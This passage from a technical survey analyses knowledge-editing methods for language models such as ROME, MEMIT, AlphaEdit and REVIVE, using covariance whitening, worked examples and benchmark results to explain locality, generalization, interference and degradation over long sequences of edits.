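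This does not show that the norm of $W$ is itself a cause, since rescaling a gated module changes the norm of the down-projection as freely as its condition number. The length of the value $Wk$ is a better candidate because it does not depend on the scaling. Norm-Anchor Scaling fixes that length directly, and MOSE preserves it for every key because it uses rotations. However, a shared feature of two successful methods is only suggestive evidence, and limiting the length of values also tends to limit the top singular value and therefore the condition number.

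A direct test that would take little compute is to raise only the few smallest singular values of $W$ before a long run of edits. This would lower the condition number substantially while hardly changing the norm of $W$ or the values it produces for typical keys. If the condition number limits how many edits the model can withstand, the model should then withstand more.

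## The covariance of inputs in a rank-one edit

ROME inverts the key covariance $C$, not the weight matrix $W$ that it edits, so the conditioning of $C$ affects an edit more directly than the conditioning of $W$. The inverse of $C$ determines which input directions the edit responds to, and so how strongly it affects a paraphrase, a similar subject or the same question in another language.

### Deriving the update

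An edit should make the matrix return a new value $v_*$ for the subject's key $k$ and change as little as possible for other keys. The residual $r=v_*-Wk$ is the change needed at $k$. Meng and colleagues look for the matrix that fits all stored key-value pairs best while returning $v_*$ exactly. If the original $W$ is already the least-squares fit to the stored pairs, this amounts to

$$\min_{\Delta W}\;\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta W k=r.$$

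The trace equals the average of $\|\Delta Wk'\|^2$ over ordinary keys $k'$, so it measures how much the edit disturbs everything else.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2\Delta W C=\ell k^\top$, where the vector $\ell$ holds one multiplier for each output. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ from the right gives $\Delta W=\tfrac12\ell\,k^\top C^{-1}$, which has rank one. The constraint then fixes $\tfrac12\ell=r/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$, and the result is the ROME update:

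$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

The edit's write direction is $r$ and its read vector is $a=C^{-1}k/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$. For any other key $k'$, the output changes by $r$ times $a\cdot k'$, which we call the transfer to $k'$. The transfer to $k$ itself is 1. Since $C$ appears only in $a$, it affects the transfer to other keys but not the write direction.

An edit that responds to inputs along an eigenvector of $C$ with a large eigenvalue changes many outputs, because ordinary text produces inputs with large components in that direction. Multiplying the key $k$ by $C^{-1}$ divides its component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the edit depends mostly on the part of the key in directions where ordinary inputs have small components. For a residual of length 1, the smallest possible disturbance is $1/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$.

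MEMIT inserts many facts at once, so it replaces the exact constraint with a compromise. Put the new keys in the columns of $K_E$ and the residuals in the columns of $R$. MEMIT minimizes

$$\|\Delta W K_E-R\|_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top\right).$$

As *AnyEdit++* (2026) shows, setting the derivative to zero leads directly to

$$\Delta W=RK_E^\top\left(\lambda C+K_EK_E^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

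For a single key this equals $r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top/(\lambda+k^\top C^{-1}k)$. The read direction is the same as in ROME, but the edit adds only part of the residual $r$ to the output for $k$. The penalty uses $C$ where ridge regression uses the identity, so $\lambda$ does not raise the small eigenvalues of $C$.

### A worked example

Let $C$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, so that its condition number is 100, and let the subject's key be $k=(1,\,0.1)$. Then $C^{-1}k=(0.01,\,0.1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k=0.02$. Dividing the first by the second gives the read vector $(0.5,\,5)$. The second coordinate of the key is a tenth of the first, but its weight in the edit is ten times as large. The table compares this edit with those we get by replacing $C$ with the identity matrix or adding a ridge term of 10 to $C$. The residual has length 1, and the last column gives the transfer to a paraphrase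 whose key is $(1,\,0)$.

| Matrix inverted | Read vector | Norm of read vector | Average squared disturbance | Transfer to paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | (0.5, 5) | 5.0 | 50 | 50% |
| $C+10I$ | (0.91, 0.91) | 1.3 | 83 | 91% |
| $I$ | (0.99, 0.10) | 1.0 | 98 | 99% |

Inverting $C$ halves the disturbance compared with using the identity, but only half of the edit transfers to the paraphrase. Adding the ridge term restores most of the transfer but loses most of the reduction in disturbance.

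How much locality an editor can gain this way depends on the condition number $\kappa$ of $C$. By Kantorovich's inequality, using the identity instead of $C$ multiplies the disturbance by at most $(\kappa+1)^2/4\kappa$, which is 25.5 for $\kappa = 100$ and 1 for $\kappa = 1$. The key $(1,\,1)$ reaches the maximum here. The disturbance is 0.99 with $C$ and 25 with the identity, and the share of the edit that transfers to $(1,\,0)$ is 1 percent with $C$ and 50 percent with the identity. Ill-conditioning improves locality because the edit can use directions in which other keys have only small components. It also makes generalization fragile, because a paraphrase with a slightly different component in such a direction receives much less of the edit, or much more.

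Inverting $C$ can also help generalization. Suppose the paraphrase has the key $(2,\,0.1)$, which differs from the edited key only in the heavily used coordinate. Ideally it would receive 100 percent of the edit, but it receives 150 percent with $C$ and 199 percent with the identity. If paraphrases differ from each other in the same directions in which ordinary keys vary, then $C$ is the best matrix to invert for generalization as well as for locality. If they differ equally in all directions, the identity is better for generalization. Measurements on real keys are needed to tell which case is closer to the truth.

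### The exact edit does not depend on scaling

Rescaling the keys of a gated feed-forward module leaves the effect of an exact ROME edit unchanged but can change the condition number of $C$. In the example, multiplying the second coordinate by 10 changes the subject's key to $(1,\,1)$ and $C$ to 100 times the identity, so the condition number falls from 100 to 1. ROME's read vector becomes $(0.5,\,0.5)$, but the disturbance is still 50 and the paraphrase still receives 50 percent.

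The same holds for any invertible change of the keys' coordinates, including whitening, and for both ROME's and MEMIT's formulas. So a large condition number of $C$ cannot explain why an exact edit fails on a paraphrase, because the same failure occurs in an equivalent model with a perfectly conditioned $C$.

The alternatives to the exact edit do depend on scaling. In the rescaled model, the identity and the ridge term both give the read vector $(0.5,\,0.5)$, and their advantage on the paraphrase disappears. The condition number tells us how much an editor stands to gain or lose by tampering with $C$. To predict where the exact edit goes, we need the whitened inner product between keys,

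$$\alpha(k,k')=\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k},$$

which is simply the transfer written out. Its numerator is the ordinary inner product of $C^{-1/2}k$ and $C^{-1/2}k'$, the two whitened keys.

### Estimating and inverting C

In practice, researchers estimate $C$ from a sample of keys. Each key $k$ adds one rank-one matrix $kk^\top$ to the estimate, so the estimate is invertible only if the sample contains at least $d$ linearly independent keys, where $d$ is the dimension of a key (6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J). MEMIT needs one fewer for a single edit, because the new key supplies the last direction.

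MEMIT's developers ran the model over 44 million tokens for each edited layer, far more than the theoretical minimum. This takes 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J, according to Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*. They repeated single and batch edits from CounterFact with much smaller samples. The edits were noticeably worse with only the minimum, but with twice the minimum, about 32,000 tokens on GPT-J, they scored nearly as well as with all 44 million. On Llama-2, MEMIT needed more keys, especially for small batches. For batches of fewer than ten edits, the matrix sometimes had no inverse, which suggests that many of the sampled keys were nearly redundant, and they had to add a small ridge term. They recommend using ten times the minimum, but did not test long sequences of edits or the model's performance on other tasks.

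A simple calculation makes these thresholds plausible. If the $n$ sampled keys were independent and Gaussian with mean zero, the edit computed from them would on average disturb ordinary outputs by

$$\frac{n-1}{n-d}$$

times the minimum. The factor is about 2 for $n=2d$ and 1.1 for $n=10d$, and it grows without limit as $n$ approaches $d$. Keys from running text are not independent, so real editors need somewhat more of them. The factor is the same for every $C$, however ill-conditioned. What matters is how far the estimate is from the true covariance after whitening, and a small sample underestimates some directions badly even if the true eigenvalues are all equal. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) suspects a related problem in editors that estimate a covariance during editing, since their whitening may amplify small-eigenvalue directions too much while they have seen few edits.

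The kind of text used to estimate $C$ matters as well as the amount. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) edits models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Estimating $C$ on partly masked text, which resembles the models' input during an edit, improved transfer to paraphrases by 2.6 percentage points compared with using clean text.

A large condition number does direct harm in finite precision. Suppose a two-by-two $C$ has eigenvalues 100 and 0.1, with eigenvectors at 45 degrees to the axes. Its entries are then 50.05 on the diagonal and 49.95 off it. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers near 50 are 0.25 apart, so all four entries round to 50 and the rounded matrix has no inverse. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) loads its models in bfloat16 for speed. Editing methods that do this should still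 accumulate and invert $C$ in a higher-precision format. The paper also avoids the computation needed for the inversion, which grows with the cube of $d$, by protecting a smaller subspace of keys instead.

### The covariance trap

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that editors would generalize better without $C$. They study edits that change several facts about one subject, such as a state's location, capital and latitude. Because these facts all share a key, the existing method MEMIT-Merge finds a single value that produces all the new answers. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it succeeded on 99 percent of prompts worded like the edit, but on only 76 percent of prompts phrased as questions with instructions on how to answer.

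To explain the gap, Liu, Si and colleagues compared two lengths on 200 samples. The tolerance is the size of the largest random noise that can be added to the new value while the model still gives the new answer with high probability. The deviation, $\|\Delta W(k'-k)\|$, is the size of the difference between what the edit adds for the original wording and for another wording. An edit should generalize if the deviation stays below the tolerance.

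| Model | Tolerance, one fact | Tolerance, several facts | Deviation with $C$ | Deviation with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.9 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Replacing $C$ with the identity reduced the deviation by a third on Qwen and by 15 percent on Llama. On Llama the deviation remained above the tolerance, so by this criterion the replacement alone does not solve the problem. The tolerance changed more than the deviation, dropping to a quarter on Qwen and a sixth on Llama when one value had to work for several facts, and $C$ did not contribute to that drop.

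The paper's explanation is that $C^{-1}$ amplifies small differences between wordings. It calls the differences minimal because the cosine similarity between keys for different wordings of a fact was 0.88 to 0.92 on Qwen. But two keys of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 differ by 45 percent of their length. The paper's mathematical argument also assumes that the difference between two wordings is perpendicular to the edited key after whitening, but then the whole edit would transfer and the deviation would be zero. The case for the trap therefore depends on the measurements.

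Replacing $\lambda C$ with the identity in MEMIT's formula complicates the measurements because it changes both the shape of the penalty and its overall size. A heavier penalty weakens the edit for every wording, which makes the deviation smaller. A matched control would rescale the identity so that both edits make the same change at the original key.

The full method, RoSE, combines the identity with a value averaged over eight phrasings of each fact. On questions with instructions, it raised efficacy over MEMIT-Merge from 75.5 to 86.7 percent on Qwen and from 75.1 to 87.3 percent on Llama. Paraphrase scores rose by 11 and 8 points, respectively. Removing the averaging lowered both efficacy and paraphrase scores. Putting $C$ back also lowered both, so the identity seems to help in practice. Keys for the tested wordings therefore probably differ more in rarely used directions than ordinary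 text would suggest.

Without $C$, locality fell only from 63.8 to 63.3 percent on Qwen. Liu, Si and colleagues conclude that $C$ is redundant, since the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular even without whitening (the average cosine was 0.04 on Qwen and 0.11 on Llama). However, their locality test is not very demanding, since every editor they ran scores within a point of the unedited Qwen model's 64.3. The keys of similar subjects are also not perpendicular. The cosine between "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" was about 0.5, and when they edited the model to say that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, it gave the same answer for the iPhone 11, with or without $C$.

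The layer matters too. They edited layers 4 to 8 and found nearly perpendicular keys through layer 11. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that raw keys in the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B did not tend to be perpendicular, although the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees. Dropping $C$ may therefore be harmless in early layers but harmful in late ones.

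### Paraphrases and key stability

Even within one layer, a subject's key is less stable than the editing formula seems to assume. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured whitened similarity on LLaMA-2 for 100 CounterFact facts, normalized so that the original key scores 1. Rephrasing the subject, for example "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", usually reduced the similarity to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. With 512 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt, it was between 0.2 and 0.9. The success rate of ROME edits fell in the same order, from 100 percent on the original prompt to 90 percent with the long context and 61 percent with a rephrased subject. Most rephrased prompts still worked, probably because many edits write a larger change than the new answer needs.

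Yan and colleagues then changed the keys while keeping the same editor and layer. They trained a small adapter that moves the keys of rephrased subjects toward the edited key in the whitened space, and a gate leaves other keys unchanged. ROME's success on rephrased subjects rose from 61 to 88 percent for phrasings used in training and from 63 to 76 percent for new ones, while locality fell by 1.5 points. This result is better evidence than a correlation would be that whitened similarity limits generalization, although the adapter also adds parameters to the edited model.

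Keys also become less stable with depth. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the average cosine similarity between a subject's keys in the original and rephrased prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 of GPT-J to about 0.50 at layer 25, and generalization fell with it. The last column below gives accuracy on rephrased questions about edited facts. The facts come from MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that combine two facts, and the edited fact was the first of the two.

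| Edited layer | Efficacy, CounterFact | Generalization, CounterFact | Rephrased questions, MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.5 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 89.6 |
| 15 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| 20 | 94.0 | 73.0 | 31.7 |

Causal tracing selects layer 5, but that layer's advantage may come from the stability of its keys. However, He and colleagues measured plain cosines, while the transfer of a ROME edit depends on whitened cosines. They also did not alter the keys at a fixed layer, so something else that changes with depth may explain the advantage.

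One result from He and colleagues suggests that the layer itself matters. To answer which country the tallest building is in, the model must first identify the building and then recall its country. When the edited fact was the first step, accuracy on the combined question fell from 28.3 percent with an edit at layer 5 to 3.3 percent at layer 20. When it was the second step, accuracy rose from 3.9 to 10.0 percent, even though edits at later layers generalize worse. Key stability cannot explain the rise. They attribute the pattern to the order of computation, since the model can use the second fact only after it has worked out the first. Writing the same fact into six layers raised the average accuracy from 16.1 to 31.6 percent but lowered locality on CounterFact from 76 to 17 percent.

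### Interference between facts

The formula for transfer to a paraphrase also gives the damage to an unrelated fact. If $k'$ is the key of another fact, a ROME edit changes that fact's value by exactly $\alpha(k,k')\,r$. Hu, Cao and colleagues derived this and extended it to sequences of edits, in which each edit adds one such term. An edit leaves another fact's value unchanged only if the two whitened keys are perpendicular.

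Hu and colleagues computed $\alpha$ for all pairs of 128 CounterFact subjects, in every layer of eleven models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. The values cluster at zero but have heavy tails, so most pairs barely interfere and a few interfere strongly. In the first layer of GPT-J, $\alpha$ is 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Editing that layer to make French the native language of one also makes it the native language of the other. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also score 1.00. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats such subjects as closely related. A simpler explanation is that the two names in each pair end in the same characters. The key comes from the subject's last token, and in the first layer it contains little information from the earlier tokens.

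Hu and colleagues also report that larger models have more sharply peaked distributions, which they interpret as a more orthogonal way of storing knowledge. Part of this sharpening would happen anyway because $d$ is larger. The average of $\alpha^2$ over ordinary keys is exactly $1/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$, and the denominator averages $d$, so a typical interference is around $1/\sqrt d$, or 1/55 for GPT-2 Small and 1/128 for GPT-J. If the bulk of the distribution narrows and a few strongly overlapping pairs stay where they are, the peak becomes sharper even if the model organizes its knowledge in the same way.

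Strong overlaps are not hard to find in a large enough sample. Yan and colleagues searched 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated prefixes whose whitened keys resembled those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for "Michael Jordan" was a passage ending in "Kobe". Their similarity scores are not divided by the subject's own $k^\top C^{-1}k$, so they show which text an edit is most likely to affect but not how strongly.

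### Transfer between languages

Verma and colleagues applied the same quantity to translations. They edited facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B and calculated how much of the edit reached the translated prompt's key. For ROME on Llama, the transfer to German peaked at about 40 percent near layer 12, but the transfer to Hindi and Urdu stayed below 8 percent in every layer.

They then fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 to bring the representations of translated facts closer together, and repeated the edits at layer 20. If low transfer were the main obstacle, the edits should now have worked much better in all four languages. Efficacy here is the percentage of translated CounterFact prompts on which the model prefers the new answer.

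| Language | Transfer before | Transfer after | Efficacy before | Efficacy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 21% | 86% | 72.6 | 61.2 |
| Chinese | 9% | 58% | 33.6 | 39.5 |
| Hindi | 2.5% | 62% | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Urdu | 1.5% | 52% | 46.7 | 59.2 |

Urdu improved a good deal, Hindi hardly at all, and German got worse. Even before the fine-tuning, Chinese had the second-highest transfer and the lowest efficacy.

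Verma and colleagues' explanation is that a different language needs a different change. Let $r_1$ be the residual of the English edit and $r_2$ the residual of an edit made in the other language. After the English edit, the translated prompt is still short by $r_2-\alpha r_1$. They split $r_2$ into parts parallel and perpendicular to $r_1$. The perpendicular part was about 0.9 times as long as $r_1$, and no value of $\alpha$ can supply it. Since $C$ affects only $\alpha$, a better-conditioned or better-estimated covariance would not help. Picking the best of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts, using information from the other language that an editor would not normally have, still left a perpendicular part 0.77 to 0.80 times as long as $r_1$.

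The efficacy scores are a weak measure of transfer, because ROME's efficacy on these facts was only 50.8 percent in English, lower than in German. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on a test of multilingual inference by 4 to 8 points, so it changed more than the keys. Still, the contrast with paraphrases makes sense, because two English phrasings of a fact need nearly the same change in value, and moving their keys closer together is enough to make the edit work for both.

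### Single edits that wreck a model

Some individual ROME edits leave a model able only to repeat a word. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli had earlier called these "disabling edits" and noticed that their updates were unusually large. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found nothing in the optimization problem that would explain them, so they examined the code.

To help edits generalize, ROME averages the subject's key over several prompts with random text in front. Call this average $\bar k$ and the key from the bare prompt $k_0$. The derivation requires the same key everywhere, but the original code mixed the two:

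$$\Delta W=\frac{(v_*-Wk_0)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{\bar k^\top C^{-1}k_0}.$$

In the correct formula, the denominator is the squared length of a whitened key, so it is always positive. Here it is an inner product between two keys and can come arbitrarily close to zero.

Whitening makes this more likely than one would expect from the raw keys. With $C$ from the worked example, suppose $\bar k=(1,\,0.1)$ and $k_0=(1,\,-0.09)$. The two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the denominator falls from 0.02 to 0.001. The read vector grows from $(0.5,\,5)$ to $(10,\,100)$, and the average squared disturbance rises from 50 to 20,000. With the identity in place of $C$, the denominator would hardly change. The bare prompt still receives exactly the intended edit, so testing efficacy on that prompt would not reveal the problem.

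Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli wrote two corrected versions of ROME. The first, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout, and the second, p-ROME, uses the bare prompt's key throughout. They made 5,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, once applying each edit to a fresh model and once applying the edits in sequence.

| Version | Setting | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME | Separate | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
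| r-ROME | Separate | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| p-ROME | Separate | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 |
| Original ROME | In sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME | In sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| p-ROME | In sequence | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

r-ROME's updates were orders of magnitude smaller than the original code's worst ones, and the sudden collapses disappeared. p-ROME also avoids the collapses, so the inconsistency must have caused them, not the averaging. On GPT-2 XL, the correction made little difference to the scores for separate edits. Long sequences of edits still gradually damaged the model, as measured by locality scores.

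Shortly before the error became known, an editor called WilKE addressed these sudden failures by choosing a different layer for each fact. r-ROME prevents the collapse without changing the layer, so WilKE's improvement does not by itself show that facts have their own proper layers. The same artifact may have affected studies that compared layers using the original code, especially at depths where keys vary more with the surrounding text and the faulty denominator is more likely to be small.

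## Which directions repeated edits disturb

Correcting ROME's code stopped the sudden collapses but not the slow damage from thousands of edits. The growing size of the accumulated update accounts for part of that damage. Direction matters as well, because two updates with the same norm can change the outputs for ordinary text by very different amounts. An update is aligned with a set of perpendicular directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ to the extent that it reads from them. As a share of the whole update, this is

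$$\frac{\sum_{j\le k}\|\Delta W v_j\|^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}.$$

Alignment on the output side is the corresponding share that the update writes along a set of output directions.

### Dominant in the weights or dominant in the inputs

"Dominant directions" can refer to the weight matrix $W$ or to the key covariance $C$. Suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100. The dominant input direction of $W$ is the first coordinate, but ordinary keys lie mostly along the second. An update of norm 1 that acts only on the first coordinate causes a mean squared change of 1 in ordinary outputs, while an update of the same norm on the second causes a change of 100. An editing method that protects the dominant direction of $W$ therefore blocks the update that disturbs ordinary outputs less and allows the one that disturbs them more. Protecting the dominant direction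 of $C$ blocks the more disruptive update.

Both coordinates matter equally to the original outputs because each contributes an average square of 100, so both singular values of $WC^{1/2}$ are 10. Rescaling the keys of a gated module doesn't change these singular values, but it can change the dominant directions of $W$. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of every key by 100 turns $W$ into a diagonal matrix with entries 0.1 and 1, so its dominant input direction becomes the second coordinate.

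### Noise in the dominant directions of the weights

Zhang and colleagues studied the dominant directions of the feed-forward matrices $W$ in LLaMA3-8B and measured general ability with four GLUE tasks. They first rebuilt each matrix from only its largest singular components. The components that make up the top 5 percent of the sum of the singular values recovered about 62.6 percent of the original performance. A small part of each matrix is therefore enough for much of what these tasks require, although guessing already scores fairly well on them because each has only two or three possible answers.

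They then divided the components into ten groups of equal energy and added random noise that acted only on one group's input directions, with the same Frobenius norm $\varepsilon$ each time. Noise in the top two groups sharply lowered performance, while noise in the bottom three had little or no effect. Because they chose where to put the noise, this is causal evidence that direction matters at a fixed norm.

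The reason could still lie in $C$. For a group $G$ of $g$ directions, the noise changes the output for a key $k$ by an average square of

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{g}\sum_{j\in G}(v_j\cdot k)^2.$$

Noise in the top input directions of $W$ may change the outputs more because ordinary keys have larger components along those directions. A companion experiment makes this explanation less likely. Its noise acted on all the input directions of $W$ but changed the output only along one group's output directions, so the average squared change was the same for every group. The results were much the same as before. The perturbations still had unequal spectral norms, despite equal Frobenius norms, because the top groups contain fewer directions and the same total noise is therefore stronger in each direction.

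The evidence from real edits is only correlational. Zhang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 rounds of 100. Editing scores and GLUE performance fell rapidly after round 10 and had collapsed almost entirely by round 20. Over the same rounds, the dominant singular vectors of the edited matrix gradually turned away from the original ones, ending nearly perpendicular to them. The same thing happened more slowly with AlphaEdit. After 10,000 edits, the highest cosine between a dominant vector and any original one was below 0.3.

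Zhang and colleagues also compared the dominant parts of the edited and original matrices as wholes, using the components in the top 10 percent of the energy. The similarity dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds. This timing weakens the case that changes to the dominant directions caused the decline in performance.

### Edits become dominant directions themselves

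Edits can create a new dominant direction without erasing the old one. If $W$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and edits raise the 1 to 50, the top singular vector changes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, but the matrix still maps $(1,0)$ to $(10,0)$. In a large matrix, a new direction that mixes many minor ones has a low cosine similarity with each of them, so strong new edits would look much like a rotation of the old structure.

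Work on undoing edits suggests that this happens. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues build on a finding by Youssef and colleagues that edits sit largely in the dominant singular directions of the edited matrix. They edited 100 CounterFact facts and then deleted the top singular components, without using the original weights. The table shows the percentage of prompts, covering 50 of these facts, on which the model's most likely next token matched the unedited model's before and after the deletion.

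| Editor | GPT-2 XL | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21 → 95 | 31 → 84 | 28 → 79 |
| MEMIT | 47 → 83 | 24 → 63 | 21 → 61 |
| AlphaEdit | 33 → 83 | 33 → 55 | 26 → 51 |

On GPT-2 XL, deleting the top components after ROME edits restored nearly all the original answers. The deleted components must therefore have contained most of the edits and little that these prompts needed. This is evidence against the idea that the top components of an edited matrix mainly encode the model's general abilities. Recovery was less complete for AlphaEdit on the two larger models, so its edits may be less concentrated in the top components, or the deletion may itself do more damage.

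Jiang and colleagues then tried to reverse 50 of the edits while keeping the other 50. They trained a gate between 0 and 1 for each entry of the top singular vectors, hypothesizing that each edit occupies only a few entries. With the gates applied after ROME edits on LLaMA3-8B, 76 percent of the targeted answers again matched the unedited model's, and 84 percent of the other edited answers stayed unchanged. But using AlphaEdit to edit the targeted facts back, toward the answers the model gave after the deletion, scored 76 and 91 percent. On ZsRE, the gates often preserved the other edits better than re-editing did. For example, on GPT-2 XL with ROME, 77 percent stayed unchanged with the gates and 47 percent with re-editing. The gates' success is therefore only weak evidence that training them located where each edit is stored.

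### Filtering edits

REVIVE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, removes the part of every update that touches the dominant directions of $W$. It writes the update in the singular vectors of the matrix, with coefficients $\alpha_{ij}=u_i^\top\Delta W v_j$, and sets a coefficient to zero if either $u_i$ or $v_j$ is among the top $k$. In matrix form, with the top singular vectors as the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$, this is

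$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}}=(I-U_kU_k^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I-V_kV_k^\top).$$

By default, $k$ is the smallest number of components that together account for at least 10 percent of the energy. The filter works with any editor that changes weights. A batch of 100 MEMIT edits on LLaMA3-8B takes about 814 seconds without the filter, which adds about 15 seconds.

The table shows scores on CounterFact for LLaMA3-8B, edited in batches of 100.

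| Model | Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 20,000 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 56.9 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 20,000 | 97.5 | 87.2 | 57.7 |

Without the filter, models edited with MEMIT scored near zero on GLUE after 3,000 edits. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86 percent of their GLUE performance after 10,000. The filter preserved locality much less well, and after 20,000 edits the filtered models scored not far above the 50 percent expected from random choice. Protecting more of the matrix improves locality but reduces generalization. When Zhang and colleagues raised the protected share from 5 to 30 percent of the energy, locality after 10,000 MEMIT edits rose from 59.7 to 71.9 and generalization fell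 from 86.0 to 67.6.

In a further check, the dominant directions no longer rotated under REVIVE. This follows from the algebra, since $W+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ still maps each protected $v_i$ to $\sigma_i u_i$, so it is not separate evidence for the theory.

The filter changes the size of updates as well as their direction. If $W$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and an update adds 0.5 to all four entries, protecting the top component leaves only the 0.5 in the lower right corner, which reduces the update's norm from 1 to 0.5. With the filter, the norm of the edited GPT-J matrix rose by only about half over 10,000 MEMIT edits, compared with about 200-fold growth without it. REVIVE's success therefore does not show how much of the benefit comes from sparing the dominant directions rather than from making smaller updates. A control could separate the two effects by shrinking each unfiltered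 update to the norm of its filtered version.

### Editing where ordinary keys are small

AlphaEdit protects the outputs for ordinary text by using the eigenvectors of $C$. An edit that reads only from eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero leaves every ordinary output unchanged. Estimated eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit needs a cutoff. Let $P$ be the projection onto the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below the cutoff $c$. AlphaEdit multiplies the update by $P$ and, for new keys $K_E$, residuals $R$ and the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits, minimizes

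$$\|\Delta W P K_E-R\|_F^2+\|\Delta W P K_p\|_F^2+\|\Delta W P\|_F^2.$$

The second term protects earlier edits, and the third keeps the update small. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, give the solution as

$$\Delta W P=RK_E^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P+K_EK_E^\top P+I\right)^{-1}.$$

For a first edit with a single key $k$, this update adds a fraction $\|Pk\|^2/(1+\|Pk\|^2)$ of the residual to the output for $k$. If the cutoff is too low, few directions are available, so $\|Pk\|$ is small and the edit is weak.

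An edit can succeed in these directions because there are many of them. Suppose 5,000 eigenvalues fall below the cutoff and each equals 0.002. A typical key then has a squared length of 10 in this subspace, and an edit to it writes 10/11, or 91 percent, of its residual. The same edit typically changes the output for another ordinary key by about 1.3 percent of that residual.

A higher cutoff allows stronger edits but protects ordinary outputs less. The average squared change to those outputs is at most $c\,\|\Delta WP\|_F^2$, and the same bound applies to the sum of all edits. If the norm of the accumulated update grows tenfold, the bound grows a hundredfold. AlphaEdit can therefore work well at first and fail later even if every edit stays in the permitted directions. Editing several layers also makes an estimate of $C$ from the unedited model less accurate, because changes in one layer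 alter the keys of the next. Which directions fall below the cutoff also depends on the scale of the keys. Rescaling a gated module preserves an exact null space but can move directions across any fixed positive cutoff.

Later tests of long editing runs gave very uneven results. In the GLUE tests of Zhang and colleagues, AlphaEdit lasted longer than MEMIT but collapsed completely after 8,000 edits, though its efficacy on ZsRE was still 91 percent after 10,000. *More Edits, More Stable* reports tests with 17,000 to 20,000 edits on four benchmarks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's efficacy ranged from 86 percent on ZsRE to 5 percent on UltraEditBench, a large set of questions built from Wikidata. On Mistral-7B, its efficacy was zero on all four benchmarks.

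Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, used a stricter test in which the edited model wrote free-form answers and another language model judged them. After sequential edits on their whole ZsRE test set, AlphaEdit scored 69 percent on efficacy and 56 percent on generalization with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 8 percent on locality. However, AlphaEdit preserved mathematical reasoning in a distilled reasoning model through 100 edits, whereas ROME reduced it almost to zero. Ren and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit's results depend on its settings and on the model, which may be why other groups report different scores.

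### Interference through write directions

AlphaEdit controls what an edit reads but not what it writes. Edits with read directions $a_i$ and write directions $b_i$ together change the output for a key $k$ by $\sum_i(a_i\cdot k)\,b_i$, with squared length

$$\sum_{i,j}(a_i\cdot k)(a_j\cdot k)(b_i\cdot b_j).$$

Interference thus depends on how strongly other edits respond to the key and how much their write directions overlap. Suppose 3,000 unrelated edits each respond to a key with a strength of 0.01 and write a vector of length 1. The output moves by 30 if they all write in the same direction, but by only 0.55 if their write directions are perpendicular to one another.

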